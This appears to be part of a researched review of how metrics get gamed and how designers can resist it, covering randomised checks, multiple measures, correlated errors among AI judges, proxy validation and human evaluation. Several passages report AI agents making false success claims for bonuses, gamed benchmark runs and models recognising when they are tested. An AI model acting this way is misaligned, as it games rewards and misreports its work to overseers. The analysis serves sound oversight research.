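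This mechanism probably won't work on an AI model in training. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and a coin toss between two sets of reward weights gives the same average reward as the weights halfway between them.

The field experiments in Chile and Gujarat tested a different kind of randomness, in when or what to inspect. The results suggest that unpredictable checks help, although in Gujarat the random rechecks were introduced with three other changes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes something similar for research papers, with random audits and a lottery to choose which results an independent team will verify. The expected penalty for fabricating a result then grows with the chance of selection, and a journal or conference can raise that chance for certain claims.

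### Using several measures, or choosing them afterwards

If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours spent in art classes, reduces the pressure to drop it. But adding measures doesn't help if people can game them all in the same way, such as when pupils cheat on tests in every subject. Each extra measure also makes the system harder to understand and is one more that the designer must protect from gaming.

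Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the argument about neglected tasks, and the Kenyan study supports keeping an easily faked signal but giving it less weight. A measure can also be useful when no reward depends on it. Officials in China under-reported PM10 but had much less reason to distort nitrogen dioxide figures, and comparing the two helped expose the gaming.

Manheim's most drastic suggestion is to choose the exact metric only after people have acted, so that they can't aim at it and the designer can ignore whatever they have gamed. However, this lets whoever chooses the metric influence who wins. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended largely on how it counted gamed runs. Manheim suggests letting an uninvolved third party decide, or limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a published list. Choosing the metric late also delays feedback, so people learn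 less about what to improve. None of the experiments described so far compares metrics chosen beforehand with metrics chosen afterward.

Designers can also reward people for reaching a standard instead of for every extra point. This limits optimisation pressure, as early stopping does in reinforcement learning. However, the standard can itself become a target. Manheim describes how airlines that had to log their crews' duty hours tried to schedule crews close to the legal maximum, which may have left them more overworked than before. The New York exam scores similarly bunched at the pass mark.

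### Manheim's design process

Manheim recommends six steps:

1. Understand the system, including what causes the outcome, who is affected and what the metric will decide.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which properties matter most, such as low cost, quick feedback, simplicity or fairness.
4. List possible measures, how each relates to the goal and what they all leave out.
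5. Plan how to use the measures, and imagine how people might game them.
6. Set a date to review the metric, and decide what would justify an earlier review.

In Hanoi, the fourth step would have led officials to ask what a tail shows about the number of rats in the sewers. For the fifth, they could have asked a few colleagues how they would collect the bounty without killing a wild rat. This is easy to see with hindsight, and nobody seems to have compared metrics designed this way with others. Manheim also warns against closing every loophole with a new rule. If a school fixes the hours teachers spend on planning, teaching and consulting colleagues, teachers can no longer choose what would help their pupils most.

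*CodeReviewBench* (2026) includes an exercise much like the fifth step. The benchmark scores code-review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions. Faking a good score should be difficult because it would mean changing how thousands of developers behave. Its designers still list ways to attack the benchmark, along with countermeasures such as replacing fixed test periods with rolling averages. They say the list isn't complete and advise users not to base decisions on the score alone.

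### How much independent checks catch

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers an AI agent that reports its own successes and earns a bonus for each one. Several checks examine each claim. Suppose that check number k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, and that the checks succeed or fail independently. A false claim gets through only if every check misses it, so the probabilities of a miss multiply:

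Share of false claims that get through = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Three independent checks that each catch half of false claims will together let through one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). A single check would have to catch 87.5 per cent of false claims to do as well.

Su uses this product as an upper limit on gaming, assuming that the penalty for a caught false claim at least cancels the gain. But a penalty that only cancels the gain may not deter the agent, because if one lie in eight gets through, the agent still gains on average by lying. Let G be the gain from a successful lie and L the net loss from a caught one. The average result of lying is G/8 − 7L/8, which is negative only if L is more than a seventh of G. With a single check that catches half of all lies, L would have to be more than G.

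Even if only one in eight false claims gets through, most accepted claims can be false. If 90 of 100 claims are false, for example, about 11 of them get through alongside the 10 true ones. Extra checks can also reject honest work. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, independently of the others, together they reject about 14 per cent.

The figure of one in eight holds only if the three checks are independent. If they have the same blind spot, they all miss the same half of false claims, and half get through. Partial overlap also lets more through. If a quarter of false claims escape every check, and each check catches two-thirds of the rest, each still catches half overall. But about 28 per cent get through all three, and adding more checks of this kind cannot bring that below 25 per cent. An agent that discovers the blind spot can put all its false claims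 there. Su notes that independence also fails if the agent can influence which check it faces.

AI judges turn out to be far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

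Effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but difficulty explained only a small part of this gap.

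Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Designers also can't always detect shared errors by looking for disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a mistake leaves no contradiction if all the models make it consistently. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

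Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that an AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. The second model may just have been a better reviewer, because two reviews by that model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The study also used ordinary errors rather than ones designed to get past a reviewer.

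Su's own simulation gives the bound little support, but it is a weak test. Basing the review on one metric instead of several raised the share of false claims only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent, but the simulation's formula for catching a false claim doesn't depend on the number of metrics.

### Checking a fast proxy against a slow outcome

A website that tries out a new feature may want to know whether people will still be visiting months later, but it usually has to decide within days, using a proxy such as clicks. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes checking the proxy against past experiments for which the slow outcome is also known. Each experiment gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the effect is the difference between their averages. PROXIMA combines three comparisons:

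- Correlation: whether experiments with larger effects on the proxy also had larger effects on the slow outcome.
- Direction: the share of experiments in which both effects had the same sign.
- Fragility: the share of subgroups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the slow outcome for all users.

Reliability = 0.6 × (correlation + 1)/2 + 0.2 × direction + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

The subgroup test checks for failures that an average can hide. For example, a change might make new users watch more videos and heavy users watch fewer. If total viewing rises, the change appears to be good for everyone.

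Amudala tested PROXIMA on an advertising dataset with 14 million records and a video dataset with about 7,000 users. The best proxy scored 0.80 on the advertising data, where 13 per cent of subgroups were fragile, and 0.62 on the video data, where 68 per cent were. Decisions based on the proxy still agreed with the slow outcome in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments.

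That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The slow outcome favoured launching the change in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the video experiments, so a rule of launching everything would have done equally well. Amudala also made the 50 advertising experiments by randomly dividing a single trial, so they all test the same treatment and differ mostly by chance. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone would also have picked the same one.

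The subgroup test can also misjudge a proxy because it compares the proxy in a subgroup with the slow outcome for everyone. Suppose the site as a whole gains users. If heavy users watch less and later leave, the proxy correctly predicted their departure, but PROXIMA counts the subgroup as fragile. If new users watch more and later leave, the proxy was wrong about them, but PROXIMA doesn't flag it. Comparing both measures within the same subgroup would solve this, given enough data. Small subgroups can also look fragile by chance, and PROXIMA doesn't correct for testing many of them.

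Amudala cites a more realistic test at Netflix, where a related method used 14 days of data to predict 63-day results in 200 real experiments. The predictions were consistent with the later results 95 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the launches recommended on the basis of the predictions were right.

Both tests use data from before anyone had a strong reason to raise the proxy. Thomas and Uminsky describe how the bank Wells Fargo treated selling several products to one customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. It then put heavy pressure on staff to sell more, and they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. That proxy could have passed a check on old data. Amudala recommends repeating the validation and continuing to measure the slow outcome periodically, which gives the designer a chance to notice if the proxy stops tracking it.

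### The case for relying less on metrics

Thomas and Uminsky doubt that better metrics are enough. They describe a target in England's health service for emergency patients to wait less than four hours. To meet it, some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they were.

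They recommend keeping metrics but using several without merging them into one score, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving the people whom the metrics will affect most. In one of their examples, the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They give no evidence on whether this reduced gaming. The English survey does show why people's own accounts help, since the patients had no target to meet.

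Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that governing AI by measurement is a trap. Developers feed benchmark results back into training, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone having to work out how. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. In their view, measurement still has some use but is unstable, and replacing each benchmark with a harder one once it stops working only delays the problem.

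Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators examine the tests as closely as the models. Every major evaluation would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to. Evaluators with different incentives would check one another, and a panel including independent researchers and affected users would ask who was being harmed and what would count as failure. Warning signs would include a sudden increase in top scores, or benchmark gains that don't appear in real use.

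Several findings support expiry dates for metrics, including the inflated coding scores in Cursor's audit and the models that recognised they were being tested. Gasser and colleagues also say that every metric decays under enough pressure, but the records suggest that this can take a long time. Most Kaggle contests, for example, showed little overfitting, and the Ladder's coarse scores would slow it further. Expiry dates would also make results harder to compare, because the results would come from different tests. No study covered here has tried using expiry dates.

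Manheim argues that a designer should abandon a metric when it would distort behaviour more than it would help. A milder option is to keep the metric for feedback but attach no reward to it. This can be hard to maintain. For example, British schools introduced a phonics check to find children who were struggling to read, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

### Judgement can be gamed too

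Replacing a number with someone's opinion changes what people game. Manheim warns that human ratings reward "sucking up" and looking busy. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*, using about 3,700 graduates with two-year government jobs in rural China. Each graduate had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative one. One, picked at random, would write the evaluation that could lead to a permanent post. Some graduates knew which supervisor it would be from the start of the year, while the others found out only at the end.

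Both supervisors also rated each graduate on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the evaluator was chosen at random, the two supervisors' ratings should have been equal on average. The evaluator's ratings were 0.22 points higher than the other supervisor's when graduates knew who the evaluator was, but the gap was 0.02 when they didn't. The published version of the study, *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, reports that graduates influenced the evaluator partly by shifting effort to tasks that the evaluator cared about and could see.

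Hiding the evaluator's identity also seems to have improved the work. Colleagues rated graduates who didn't know their evaluator at 5.34, compared with 5.12 for those who did. These ratings are opinions too, but the graduates who didn't know also had 2.4 per cent higher monthly pay, which included extra for overtime and night shifts. This is the best experimental support for Manheim's advice on secrecy and randomisation, although the experiment applied them to a human judge instead of a formula.

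The experiment also suggests why it helps to keep some numbers alongside judgement. The researchers discovered the favouritism by comparing two sets of ratings, and a single supervisor's opinion would not have revealed it.
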